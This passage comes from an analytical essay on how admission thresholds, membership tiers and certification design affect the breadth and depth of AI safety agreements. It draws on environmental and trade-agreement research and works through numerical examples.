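A leader may also lower its quality while a standard is still under discussion. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming*, model two competing firms, one with a better product than the other. A minimum standard reduces the leader's profits because it forces the weaker firm to make a product closer to the leader's. If the leader can commit to a quality before the regulator acts, it chooses a lower one than it otherwise would, and the regulator responds with a weaker standard. The ratchet effect also discourages good performance, but it applies to members after they have joined.

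In the four-member example, suppose that negotiators intend to set the threshold one point above the best current performance and keep it there for ten years, and that the costs in the model are yearly. If the leader stays at 8, the threshold will be 9, and the leader will lose 0.5 a year, or 5 in all. If it drops to 7 for the year before the decision, it will lose 0.5 once, and the threshold will be 8, its preferred level. The leader therefore does one point less in that year, and in every year of the agreement, than it would have done with the threshold at 9. The member with a standalone level of 6 would join at either threshold, so it also does one point less under the agreement. But the member with a standalone level of 4 joins at 8 and would have stayed out at 9. The leader's tactic therefore happens to correct a threshold that would have been too high, and total safety under the agreement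 is 26 instead of 24.

Holding back only works if the leader's performance affects the threshold. Negotiators who want wide membership will probably base the threshold on what the weakest desirable member can manage, in which case the leader gains nothing by holding back. The tactic therefore makes more sense in an ambitious agreement among a few frontier companies or states than in a broad agreement with a low threshold. It also becomes less attractive as the number of potential members grows, because each has less influence on the threshold but still bears the full consequences of lowering its own safety.

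Leaders may also want strict standards. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, shows that firms sometimes use the scientific information they provide to get stricter rules for their own products. An AI company at 8 might welcome a threshold of 7 if it kept weaker competitors out of the market. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government efforts to slow AI development would mainly protect established firms. A company with this motive has no reason to understate what it can do, but the standard it prefers may not be the one that reduces risk most.

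### A weak scheme can replace a strict law

Experimental evidence supports the view that voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied voters, activists and government officials, all groups that press for environmental rules. Relatively modest programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

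The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This complicates the usual defence of a low threshold, that it attracts more members, because an undemanding scheme that the whole industry joins may do more to prevent a law than a demanding one with a few members.

Suppose a legislature is about to require level 7, and a company would choose 5 for its own reasons. It and other companies then announce an agreement with a threshold of 3, and legislators drop the bill. The company stays at 5, which is two points less than the law would have required but no less than it did before. Its effort falls only if the prospect of the law had already raised it. For example, the company might have gone up to 6 to try to show legislators that the law was unnecessary. Once the agreement has satisfied them, it can return to 5.

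Either loss can occur only if the law is a real possibility and is stricter than the agreement. The experiments cannot show how often this is so, because they measured people's attitudes, and many popular bills never pass. If no law was coming, a threshold of 3 causes neither loss and may raise the effort of the weakest companies.

Pre-emption can also have benefits. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* accepts that replacing public rules with private ones may sometimes help, because self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange. But the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and they depend on firms making a genuine effort. A delay that may be tolerable for a pollutant that builds up slowly is harder to defend for AI, because the systems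 a law was meant to cover may be out of date by the time legislators return to it.

The experiments are weaker evidence about states, which have no legislature above them. A weak treaty could take the place of a stronger one if governments and voters felt they had dealt with the problem. It could also give governments a forum for negotiating something better.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Two well-known studies of voluntary environmental programmes reached different conclusions about whether members improved. One examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, requires its members to join. The other examined ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, which is open to any firm. Both programmes call for members to set up a system for managing their environmental impact. ISO 14001 does not require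 a good record, so a facility that often breaks the law can join if it is willing to pay for the system.

In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found no sign that membership in Responsible Care had reduced companies' pollution. They blamed the lack of penalties. The association that ran the program did threaten to expel companies that consistently fell short, but a threat has little effect if members do not expect anyone to carry it out.

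Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities covered by clean air law, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance. To allow for differences between facilities that joined and those that did not, they first estimated how likely each one was to join, and they also adjusted for its compliance record in 1995 and 1996, before the programme could have had any effect. They concluded that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

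Much of that estimate comes from the adjustments. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The larger, adjusted estimate is right only if the statistical model correctly predicts what the certified facilities would have done without the programme. The model assumes, among other things, that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. This is plausible, because American clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, but it is hard to verify.

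Outside audits are a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies than sanctions or management systems. Potoski and Prakash found no clear mechanism in ISO 14001 for punishing members that break its rules, and both programmes required management systems. But ISO 14001 requires an annual audit for recertification, while Responsible Care did not make outside audits compulsory in the years that King and Lenox studied. A company that fails an audit may lose its certificate, which is a kind of penalty. The regulators and plant managers whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed often said that audits discouraged deliberate shirking. However, Potoski and Prakash present the effect of audits as a conjecture, because their data record only whether a facility had joined, not which part of the programme changed its behaviour.

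Audits would also be less effective when a company falls short through ignorance. Potoski and Prakash note in their 2013 review that small firms may join because a large customer insists, and then lack the staff or knowledge to meet their obligations. Training might help such a firm more than the threat of expulsion. Small AI developers could be in the same position if their customers demanded a safety certificate.

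The two studies also differ in that King and Lenox measured pollution, while Potoski and Prakash measured legal compliance. A facility can install the right equipment and file its reports on time while emitting as much as before, so better compliance at ISO 14001 facilities does not by itself contradict the result for Responsible Care. In a later study, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash reported that certified facilities had also reduced their emissions more than others. This finding strengthens the contrast between the programmes but does not isolate the effect of audits. Companies had to join Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, whereas ISO 14001 facilities chose the programme itself and may have been more willing to change.

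Neither study was designed to test whether the best performers relaxed after joining. Little improvement among Responsible Care members could mean that the programme changed none of them, or that weak companies improved while strong ones got worse by a similar amount. The ISO 14001 study comes closer to an answer because Potoski and Prakash repeated their analysis using only facilities with perfect compliance records. Certification still reduced the time these facilities later spent out of compliance, by about 6.5 percentage points. Good performers apparently did not slacken on compliance, even though the programme would have admitted them with much worse records. But a facility that complies fully with the law may still be able to do much more for the environment, and the compliance data cannot show whether certification made it less willing to try.

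## Does a higher threshold deepen cooperation or only shrink membership?

If a low threshold leaves most members doing what they did before, the obvious remedy is to raise it, but fewer states or companies may then join. In the four-member example, raising the threshold from 6 to 8 drives out the weakest member and leaves total safety unchanged. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth, and they disagree about how common it is.

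### Starting small and admitting others later

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an agreement should end up deeper if it starts with committed states and admits others in sequence than if it admits everyone at once.

The reason is that members in their model set a single policy for the whole group and need a two-thirds majority to change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eleven states each want a different pollution limit, from 1 for the cleanest to 11 for the dirtiest. They start with a very loose limit and tighten it one point at a time as long as two-thirds agree.

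If all eleven states join at once, each change to the limit needs eight votes. The limit stops at 8, because only seven states want it any lower. If the five cleanest states start alone, each change needs only four votes, and they get the limit down to 4 before admitting the others one by one. Once all eleven have joined, seven states want to loosen the limit, but they need eight votes, so it stays at 4. The kind of supermajority rule that makes ISO standards hard to raise can also keep later members from loosening a strict one.

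The example assumes that the dirtiest state will join at 4, but it may not want to. The founders have to wait until outsiders become more willing, or offer them something, which in an AI agreement between states might be access to chips. Sequential admission therefore still requires a large membership benefit, but it gives the founders time to build one.

Downs and colleagues offer evidence that gradual expansion helps explain the depth of the European Union (EU) and of some environmental agreements. The EU fits the argument well because it began with six states that wanted more integration than their neighbours would accept. But founders choose how many states to invite, and they may start small on the issues where a few governments already want to go far. Such an agreement might have become deep even if it had admitted more states at the start.

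### Must every member do the same?

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation to the assumption that all members must set their policy at the same level. If they must, a reluctant newcomer pulls the common level towards its own preference. The assumption is sometimes right, as with Europe's single currency. But the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, left members with different levels of emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol set each member its own target for greenhouse gases.

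In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes which others to invite and what each should do. If any invited state refuses, the bargaining starts again with a new proposer. Each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and would like everyone else's to be zero, so it will accept a cut in exchange for cuts by others. The trade-off between breadth and depth then disappears, and a broader agreement can even be deeper.

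For example, suppose states A and B would choose pollution levels of 10 and 6 on their own. Each state's loss is the squared distance from its own preferred level plus the square of each other state's pollution. If they agree on the levels that minimise their combined loss, A cuts to 5 and B to 3. If C, which prefers 12, also joins, the best levels for the three together are 3.3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. A and B both cut more after the dirtiest state joins, because their pollution now harms another member and C has large cuts to offer in return.

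In the same calculation, C does better by staying out. It loses 79 if it joins but only 34 if it stays outside at 12 while A and B keep to their two-state deal. Gilligan deliberately models benefits that nobody can withhold from outsiders, and recognises that this gives states a reason to free-ride. AI safety agreements are meant to solve that problem with rewards members can withhold, such as chips or market access.

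An admission threshold lies between the two models. It sets a common minimum rather than a common level of effort, so a leader doesn't have to reduce its effort when a weaker state joins. Lowering the threshold reduces effort only among members that were raising theirs to meet it. Some trade-off remains for those members, and only different standards for different members could remove it.

Gilligan also argues that founders of important agreements have often wanted many members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs after the Second World War, started with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies. Its members soon admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries. The Montreal Protocol came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. For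 AI, too, the number of members matters less than whether they include the states and companies that build the most dangerous systems.

### The power of the leading state

The founders' power also affects what they ask for. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, model a leading state that, in each period, picks a group of partners and how much effort to demand from them. Each state's effort contributes to a public good, and larger states contribute more with the same effort. The leader knows that some states will refuse if it asks for too much.

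In Stone and colleagues' model, a trade-off between breadth and depth emerges from the leader's choices rather than being assumed. A very large leading state forms a small group whose members contribute a lot. As the leader's strength declines, participation generally rises and members contribute less. One plausible reason is that a dominant state can threaten its partners with a bigger loss if it stops contributing, while a weaker leader has to make up the total from many small contributions.

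Under this model, we would expect a small, demanding AI agreement if one state controlled most advanced chips and computing power, and a broader, shallower one if several states shared that control. But the model has a single leader, so we can infer little from it about two rivals that each try to build their own group.

A government may prefer breadth because of its interests as well as its view of what works. Stone and colleagues recall that at the climate summit in The Hague in 2000, the United States wanted wider adherence to shallow rules, while the European Union wanted deeper changes in rich countries and more tolerance for developing ones. Britain traditionally wanted a wider EU with looser coordination. A state that dislikes strict AI rules could likewise push for wide membership to weaken them.

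### How sponsors choose a standard and a size

When companies join a certification programme, its sponsor has to choose the standard and the number of members together. The green certification model of van 't Veld and Kotchen shows how the two choices interact. Each of n member firms meets a standard θ, and social welfare is

W = n[f(θ) − αθ − c(n)] + Nβg(nθ).

Here f(θ) is a buyer's private gain from a greener product, αθ is the extra cost of making it, and c(n) is each member's share of the programme's running costs. The last term is the public benefit to all N consumers, which depends on the members' total effort, nθ, and is weighted by β.

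As membership grows, the running cost per member first falls, because more firms share the fixed costs, and then rises, because a bigger programme is harder to negotiate and monitor. The label may also lose some of its appeal when everyone has it. Economists call this crowding, as in Buchanan's example of a swimming pool. Crowding is a reason to keep the club small, but every extra firm adds to the public benefit, which is a reason to make it large.

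The best standard satisfies f′(θ) + Nβg′(nθ) = α, so it is stricter when the public benefit is larger. The group is at its best size when a newcomer's private gain plus its contribution to the public benefit equals the loss from crowding that it imposes on existing members. Both conditions contain θ and n, so a sponsor that changes the standard should usually change the size as well.

The outcome depends on the sponsor's aims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f(θ) is 4√θ, α is 1, and c(n) is 1 + (n − 10)²/100. An industry association that wants the largest gain for each member sets the standard at 4 and admits ten firms, for a total effort of 40. If it let anyone in at that standard, about 27 firms would join before crowding used up their gains, and the total would be 109. An environmental group that wants the largest total would set the standard at about 11. Six of those 27 firms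 would then stay out, but the total would be more than 230, which is much better for the environment.

Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that a government must treat firms equally and so cannot turn away any that meet the standard. They find that the government may do better to leave the programme to industry if the public benefit is small, or to environmental groups if the benefit is large. If consumers can tell when a programme is too big for its standard to be credible, a government may deliberately choose imperfect monitoring to limit membership indirectly.

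AI companies that ran their own certification scheme would resemble the industry association. They would have a reason to keep the group small and the standard modest, though competition law might stop them from excluding qualified rivals. The model treats firms as identical, so it leaves out the problem of leaders and laggards. It also assumes that only total effort matters, which is doubtful for many AI risks.

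### What happened as the GATT and WTO grew

The GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), grew from a small group of founders to include most of the world, roughly as Downs and colleagues recommend. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, tested whether they became less effective as they grew by estimating whether the effect of joint membership on trade changed with the number of members. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries, with 681,086 observations of one country's annual imports from another between 1948 and 2012. The model controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries, and for anything that changed an importer's or exporter's trade with all its partners in a given year.

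With ten members, the GATT raised trade between any two of them by about 20%. By about 1964, when it had around 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO started in 1995 with 98 members and an effect of almost 50%, but by 2005, when it had around 148 members, that effect was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A second method, which keeps pairs of countries that did not trade, gave weaker support. With over a million observations, it showed no effect of the GATT at any membership size, and so no trade-off. The WTO still had a positive effect when it had fewer than about 125 members. With a third approach and an older dataset, the GATT's effect fell as membership grew but never disappeared. The finding is therefore fairly consistent for the WTO, but for the GATT it depends on the method.

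Bearce and colleagues blame deciding by consensus, which gave every member a veto. Members could block new rules, so governments that had promised lower tariffs could protect their industries in other ways. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling. The WTO removed that power, but a single member can still stop the appointment of appeal judges, and the United States has done so.

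This is a problem for sequential admission. In the voting example, the founders' strict limit survived because newcomers lacked the votes to loosen it. The GATT's tariff rules also survived, but its members found ways around them, and the veto made it hard to respond. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it kept an old list of safety tests while developers built systems the tests did not cover.

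The growth in membership may not have caused the decline, however. Membership rose almost continuously, so its effect on trade between members is hard to separate from the effects of other changes over time. Tariffs were very high after the war and governments made the easiest cuts first, which might explain much of the GATT's early success. Bearce and colleagues also note that the terms for joining tended to become more demanding. If they did, the decline is not evidence that a falling admission threshold weakened the GATT or WTO. It points more to the decision rule, and an AI agreement can admit many states without giving each a veto.

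Other research gives less support to the trade-off. Bearce and colleagues cite studies that compared agreements at the time of their creation and found little sign that those with more members required less. That fits Gilligan's argument and suggests that breadth may do more harm when members try to change an agreement than when its founders first write it.

### High rewards, few members

Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, found that among the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programmes, those that offered the biggest rewards had the fewest members. One would expect the opposite, because a bigger reward should make companies more willing to meet a higher threshold.

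| Programme | Entry requirement | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A short letter promising to release less of any of 17 chemicals | A certificate | About 1,300 |
| Performance Track | A 29-page application, an assessed management system and a good legal record | Publicity, fewer routine inspections and lighter reporting | 533 |
| Project XL | Long negotiations with regulators and community groups | Waivers of particular rules | About 50 |

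The rewards were larger in the stricter programmes but often not large enough. The agency estimated that regulatory relief under Performance Track would save a facility an average of about $1,350 a year, which is little return for a long application and an 11-page annual report. Project XL saved Intel millions of dollars, but an agreement took an average of 26 months, and early applicants spent about $350,000 each on their proposals. In the one-threshold model, doubling the improvement required of a member quadruples its cost, so the benefit must also quadruple to keep pace.

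Coglianese and Nash scored 29 programmes active in 2004 on how strict their entry requirements were and how valuable their benefits were. The three programmes with the strictest requirements all offered high benefits, and average membership fell as requirements became stricter. SunWise, which taught schools about sun exposure and required almost nothing of them, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures had three members, and required training and several risk assessments in return for faster approval of new chemicals.

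The averages are weak evidence because Coglianese and Nash could not adjust for the number of organisations eligible for each programme, and there are far more schools than chemical companies. Comparing awards within one programme avoids some of that problem. An air-quality programme for schools had an easy award with 54 members and a harder one with 44. Both awards were for school districts and offered similar benefits, so the harder entry requirements probably explain part of the difference, though the numbers are small.

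Their explanation is that an agency risks political embarrassment if it gives a company relief from regulation and the company later causes a serious accident. Critics therefore demand stricter entry whenever the rewards increase. A government that offered certified AI companies faster approval or lighter supervision would probably face the same pressure. The one-threshold model treats the threshold and the benefit as separate choices, but a real sponsor may not be free to raise the benefit without also raising the threshold.

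The larger programme, 33/50, was not clearly more effective. Releases of the chemicals it covered fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but 28% of the fall came before the programme began, and other laws restricted some of the same chemicals. Coglianese and Nash cite one study that found a substantial effect in the chemical industry and another that found no reduction in most industries. Up to 40% of participating companies made promises too vague for the agency to quantify. The agency's inspector general also found that some members of Performance Track, despite its strict entry requirements, did worse than the average for their sector.

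### Did the Helsinki Protocol reduce pollution?

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which aimed to reduce acid rain, required every European state that joined to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that ratifying countries made significant cuts, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

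Ringquist and Kostadinova explain this by which countries chose to join. Countries that were already reducing emissions had the least to lose by signing, so a simple comparison of members with non-members attributes to the protocol cuts that would have happened anyway. If they are right, the protocol had no depth in the sense used here. A threshold that sounds demanding, such as a 30% cut, can still be below what the countries willing to join would have done on their own.

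Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, disagree. They concluded that the Helsinki Protocol reduced members' emissions by about 3% a year, which would add up to more than a fifth over eight years. They followed 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and compared the yearly percentage change in emissions before and after the protocol, for participants and non-participants, allowing each country its own long-run trend. To check that the result was not due to chance, they also generated 1,000 imaginary protocols, assigned countries to them at random and estimated their "effects".

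Their method accounts for lasting differences between countries better than a comparison of emission levels does. It would still give a misleading result if the signatories had already decided to speed up their cuts in the mid-1980s, with or without a protocol. It is therefore reasonable to think the protocol had some effect, but the size of that effect remains in doubt.

The 1994 Oslo Protocol weakly supports Gilligan's argument. It replaced the flat 30% cut with separate limits for different countries. Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom signed it after refusing the earlier one. Aakvik and Tjøtta estimate that it had a slightly larger effect, about 4% a year. But membership grew only from 22 to 25, and cleaner technology or a change of government may also have made signing easier.

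### Which members' safety matters most?

If breadth and depth do conflict, the right threshold depends on whether the overall risk is determined by the least careful member (weakest-link), the total of everyone's efforts (additive) or the most successful effort (best-shot).

In the four-member example, the answer differs for each. The table adds a threshold of 12, which only the strongest member would meet. It also includes a chance of disaster, assuming that a member at level 0 would certainly cause one and that each additional point of safety halves the chance.

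| | No agreement | T = 6 | T = 8 | T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' levels | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 2, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 12 |
| Lowest level | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| Highest level | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 31% | 5% | 26% | 31% |

A threshold of 6 works best for a weakest-link risk, while 6 and 8 work equally well for an additive one. For a best-shot risk, neither 6 nor 8 helps, but 12 raises the best effort by half. A threshold that only one member can meet is more like a prize than an agreement, but a few leading companies of similar ability could form a real club at that level.

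The last row shows that breadth can matter a lot even when the weakest member does not determine the overall risk alone. All four members can cause a disaster in this version, but the weakest, at level 2, has a one-in-four chance of doing so. Further improvements by members already at 6 hardly affect the overall risk.

This conclusion depends on the weakest member being able to cause a disaster. If it has no advanced AI, only the other three could cause one. The chance of a disaster is then 3.5% with a threshold of 6 and 1.2% with a threshold of 8, so the higher threshold is better. Including a state without frontier developers or large data centres may be a poor reason to lower the standard for everyone else. That could change if the state later acquired the technology, or if developers moved there to avoid the rules.

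Theft of a dangerous AI model comes close to a weakest-link risk, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least secure company that has a model of similar ability. So does the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, since other companies' safeguards don't protect anyone once such a model is freely available. Accidents with highly capable systems are also weakest-link risks if a single accident could do worldwide harm. These risks favour a threshold that every capable developer can be persuaded to meet, provided it is high enough to prevent the harm.

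Precautions against smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud with AI tools, are closer to additive. Each company's precautions prevent some cases, and one careless company doesn't cancel out the rest unless criminals can easily switch to its product. A higher threshold may be worthwhile here even if the agreement loses a few members.

Research into new ways to control AI systems is the clearest best-shot case, because one successful laboratory might be enough. A small group with a high threshold could concentrate money and talent on the problem. But a discovery protects people only where developers use it. Getting every dangerous developer to adopt it is a weakest-link problem, so the agreement may need many more members once a laboratory succeeds.

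The type of risk also affects how long founders can safely take to admit members in sequence. A small group working on a best-shot problem loses little by waiting to admit others, but if the weakest link decides the outcome, every capable developer left outside is a danger. The GATT and WTO took almost half a century to grow from ten members to about a hundred. An AI agreement that aimed to prevent a weakest-link disaster would probably have to admit the most capable states and companies from the start, even if that required a lower threshold.

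## Do membership tiers restore the incentive to improve?

If an AI agreement has to admit every capable developer from the start, the safest members will probably have passed its threshold long ago. Tiers are one way to give those members a reason to do more. The agreement keeps its low entry standard, adds a higher one, and reserves some of the benefits for members that meet it. But most sponsors have a limited amount to offer, and whatever they reserve for leaders makes entry less attractive to everyone else.

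### Dividing the same benefit

The four-member example shows how narrow the margin can be. The members, which may be states or companies, have standalone safety levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A member that moves away from its standalone level loses half the square of the distance. With one threshold at 6 and a benefit of 10, all four join and total safety is 26. Now suppose the sponsor cannot add to the benefit and divides the 10 between an entry tier at 6 and an upper tier at 9.5.

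| Standalone level | One threshold at 6, worth 10 | Entry worth 8.2, upper tier 1.8 more | Entry worth 7, upper tier 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 (stays out) |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Total safety | 26 | 27.5 | 23.5 |
| Value of benefits given out | 40 | 34.6 | 24 |

When entry is worth 8.2, the weakest member still joins, because reaching 6 costs it 8. The leader moves from 8 to 9.5, which costs it about 1.1 and earns it another 1.8. The two members in the middle stay at 6, because earning the same 1.8 would cost even the nearer one 6.1. Total safety rises to 27.5, and the sponsor gives out less because only one member now receives the full benefit.

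With the standards still at 6 and 9.5, making the upper tier more generous worsens the outcome. If entry is then worth only 7, the weakest member stays out and remains at 2. The leader does no more than before, since an upper-tier benefit of 1.8 was already enough to make it improve, and the total falls to 23.5.

Tiers can help if the benefit can be divided, if some member is close enough to the next tier to reach it, and if joining is still worthwhile for the weakest member the agreement needs. Research money is easy to divide. A vote in the agreement's governing body is harder to divide, and a sponsor with little else to offer may not be able to create a useful second tier.

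The comparison with 26 also overstates the advantage of tiers. A single threshold at 6 leaves the weakest member with 2 to spare, so the sponsor could raise the threshold to about 6.47 and everyone would still join, bringing the total to 27.4. The best pair of tiers has entry at about 5.16 worth 5 and an upper tier at about 9.16 worth 5 more. The leader and the member with a standalone level of 6 then both reach the upper tier, and the total is 28.6, although the two weakest members stop at 5.16. Three tiers can do slightly better. If entry at 6 is worth 8, and further steps at 7.4 and 9.4 are worth 1 each, the total is 28.8, because each upper step moves a different member.

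These gains are small, and the sponsor can get them only if it knows quite precisely what members would do on their own. In all of these finely tuned designs, the weakest member gains little or nothing by joining, so it would stay out if the sponsor slightly overestimated its interest. The cruder threshold at 6 leaves some room for error.

Adding a lower tier to a demanding agreement can lead some members to choose a lower level. With one threshold at 8, the members with standalone levels of 4 and 6 both rise to 8, and the weakest member stays out. Suppose the sponsor adds an entry tier at 6 worth 8.2 and leaves a further 1.8 for reaching 8. The weakest member now joins at 6, but the two in the middle also stop at 6. The members' levels total 26 either way. The lowest level rises from 2 to 6, which is a large improvement if the weakest member determines the risk but makes no difference if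 only the total matters.

### The case for a single cutoff

A single pass-fail cutoff beats membership tiers in the setting that Augias and Perez-Richet analyse. In their model, the designer's rule gives each level of performance a probability of winning a prize. A candidate with an 82% chance of a prize worth 10 is in much the same position as a member that receives benefits worth 8.2 for certain. Tiers therefore correspond to a rule in which the probability rises in several steps, but the best rule has only one step, from 0% to 100%.

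Roughly, the proof shows that a compromise between two rules never beats the better of the two, so we only need to consider rules that are not compromises between others. These all rise in steps, and the best of them has a single step from zero to one.

The proof assumes that strong candidates are scarce, that the cost of improving rises with the square of the distance, as in the four-member example, and that the designer's gain from a selected candidate rises in proportion to the candidate's level. The single cutoff remains best if there are fewer prizes than candidates, though it rises if more candidates would otherwise qualify than there are prizes. It also remains best if the designer cares about candidates' costs, though it is then lower. The cutoff also falls when improving costs more.

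All of this is plausible for AI, where few developers are near the frontier. But the designer's objective fits a safety agreement poorly. Augias and Perez-Richet multiply each candidate's level by its chance of selection and add up the results, so a candidate with an 82% chance counts for 82% of its level. A treaty should count every member's safety in full, whatever share of the benefits that member receives.

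This difference reverses the ranking in the example. Under the single threshold, everyone receives the whole benefit, so both measures give 26. Under tiers with entry worth 8.2, the treaty's measure gives 27.5. On the other measure, the three members at 6 count for 82% of their combined 18 points, or about 14.8, and the leader adds 9.5, for a total of 24.3. A university or grant-maker with this objective would therefore keep the single threshold.

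Some agreements may resemble the university more closely. If the benefit is access to advanced chips, a member that receives fewer of them can probably do less damage, so its precautions matter less. Weighting each member's safety by its share of the chips would then make some sense, and the argument for a single cutoff would be somewhat stronger. That argument is weaker for rewards that don't make a member more dangerous, such as lower tariffs or a good reputation.

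### When buyers pay for each extra point

The sponsor also doesn't have to ration reputation as it does chips. If buyers can see how safe each company is, they can pay the leader more without paying the others less. In *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024), a certifier decides how much to reveal about each company's quality, and buyers then pay a price equal to the quality they expect. More able companies can produce the same quality at lower cost.

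Suppose cost is the square of quality divided by twice the company's ability. If the certifier publishes exact grades, each company chooses a quality equal to its ability, because beyond that point another unit of quality costs more than buyers will pay. Under a minimum standard, however, a company that fails earns nothing, so it will raise its quality to as much as twice its ability in order to pass. The table applies this to four companies, assuming that a company with nothing to gain or lose by passing chooses to pass.

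| Ability | Exact grades for all | Exact grades from 4 upwards | Pass-fail at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total quality | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Lowest quality | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Exact grades for everyone produce the lowest total here, even though they reward every improvement. A minimum standard of 4 gets more from the weakest company and still lets the leaders earn more by going further. The demanding pass-fail test produces the largest total, but the weakest company gives up altogether.

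Xiao shows that the best grading scheme depends on how ability is distributed. For a certifier that wants the highest average quality and uses no randomness, pass-fail is best when higher levels of ability are more common than lower ones. If most companies are in the middle, the certifier should give exact grades above a minimum. If higher levels of ability are rarer, it should still give exact grades, but set a minimum that every company meets. Two separate clusters of ability can justify both a high pass and a low pass.

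Augias and Perez-Richet recommend pass-fail when strong candidates are rare, while Xiao recommends low entry and detailed grades. The two results are compatible because they assume different rewards. In the first, the prize is worth the same to everyone who passes, so the designer can favour the best candidates only by giving the rest a worse chance of getting it. In Xiao's market, buyers pay more for higher quality. An AI agreement among companies might therefore grant all its material benefits at one threshold and publish detailed scores above it, so that leaders compete for reputation without reducing the benefit for weaker members.

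Xiao's model probably overstates how much either design would achieve. In the model, a company that fails to qualify does no safety work, whereas real developers have their own reasons to do some. The model's buyers also pay for every unit of quality they can verify, which real customers are unlikely to do for precautions against catastrophe.

### The stigma of a lower tier

Under a single threshold, a member at 6 has the same label as the leader. With an upper tier, outsiders can see that the member has not reached it, which could hurt its reputation. In the two-tier example, the weakest member gains only 0.2 by joining, so a slight loss of reputation would be enough to keep it out.

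Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study this stigma when sellers can choose between a strict certifier and a lenient one. Their main example is academic publishing, where an author can send a paper to a top journal and, if it rejects the paper, try a less demanding one. Readers of the second journal don't know which papers have been rejected elsewhere, so they become suspicious of them all.

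In the model, products that deserve any certificate are of either high or low quality, and sellers do not know which kind they have. Let ρ be the share of high quality, and x the share of sellers that try the strict certifier first. If nobody outside learns of rejections, the chance that a product with the lower certificate is of high quality is

(1 − x)ρ / [1 − x + x(1 − ρ)].

If ρ is one half, this chance is 50% when every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, 33% when half of them try the strict one first, and zero when all do. The stigma reinforces itself, because sellers have another reason to try the strict certifier first when a lower certificate is held in low regard. They are more likely to risk it if they are patient and if rejections rarely become known.

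In the extension most relevant to a safety agreement, sellers can work to improve their chance of high quality. Those that plan to go straight to the lenient certifier make the least effort possible, since it gives good and adequate products the same certificate. Sellers that try the strict certifier first work harder. A lower tier that carries some stigma may therefore encourage effort, provided that members still think that tier is worth joining.

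Farhi and colleagues find that publishing rejections never makes sellers worse off, but it can lead them to stop trying for the higher certificate, and quality then falls. An AI agreement that announced every failed application to its upper tier might likewise discourage members from applying. The agreement could instead let companies apply confidentially, though a state's application would be harder to keep secret. Confidentiality would make it harder for outsiders to hold members to account.

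The model is of little help in judging whether tiers would narrow membership, because its sellers cannot sell anything without a certificate and so accept the lower one however little it is worth. A state can leave an agreement and manage without the label. An agreement can also have each member inspected once and assigned the tier it has earned, an option separate certifiers lack. In the model, this exact grade saves sellers from waiting for a second application, and it replaces the separate certificates when grading is cheap and sellers have no strong wish to hide the details. However, a member would still face the embarrassment of a low grade.

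### Companies may prefer an easy pass

Companies that choose their own tests may not want grades at all. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller that picks a test without knowing how good its product is, then decides whether to disclose the result. Some tests produce no usable result, so buyers can't tell whether a seller that discloses nothing failed the test or got no result.

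This makes it valuable for a seller to prove that its product is better than those buyers hear nothing about. Finer distinctions among good results don't help the seller on average, because what it gains when its product deserves a high grade is offset by what it loses when its product only just passes. If detailed tests are more expensive or less reliable, sellers choose pass-fail tests.

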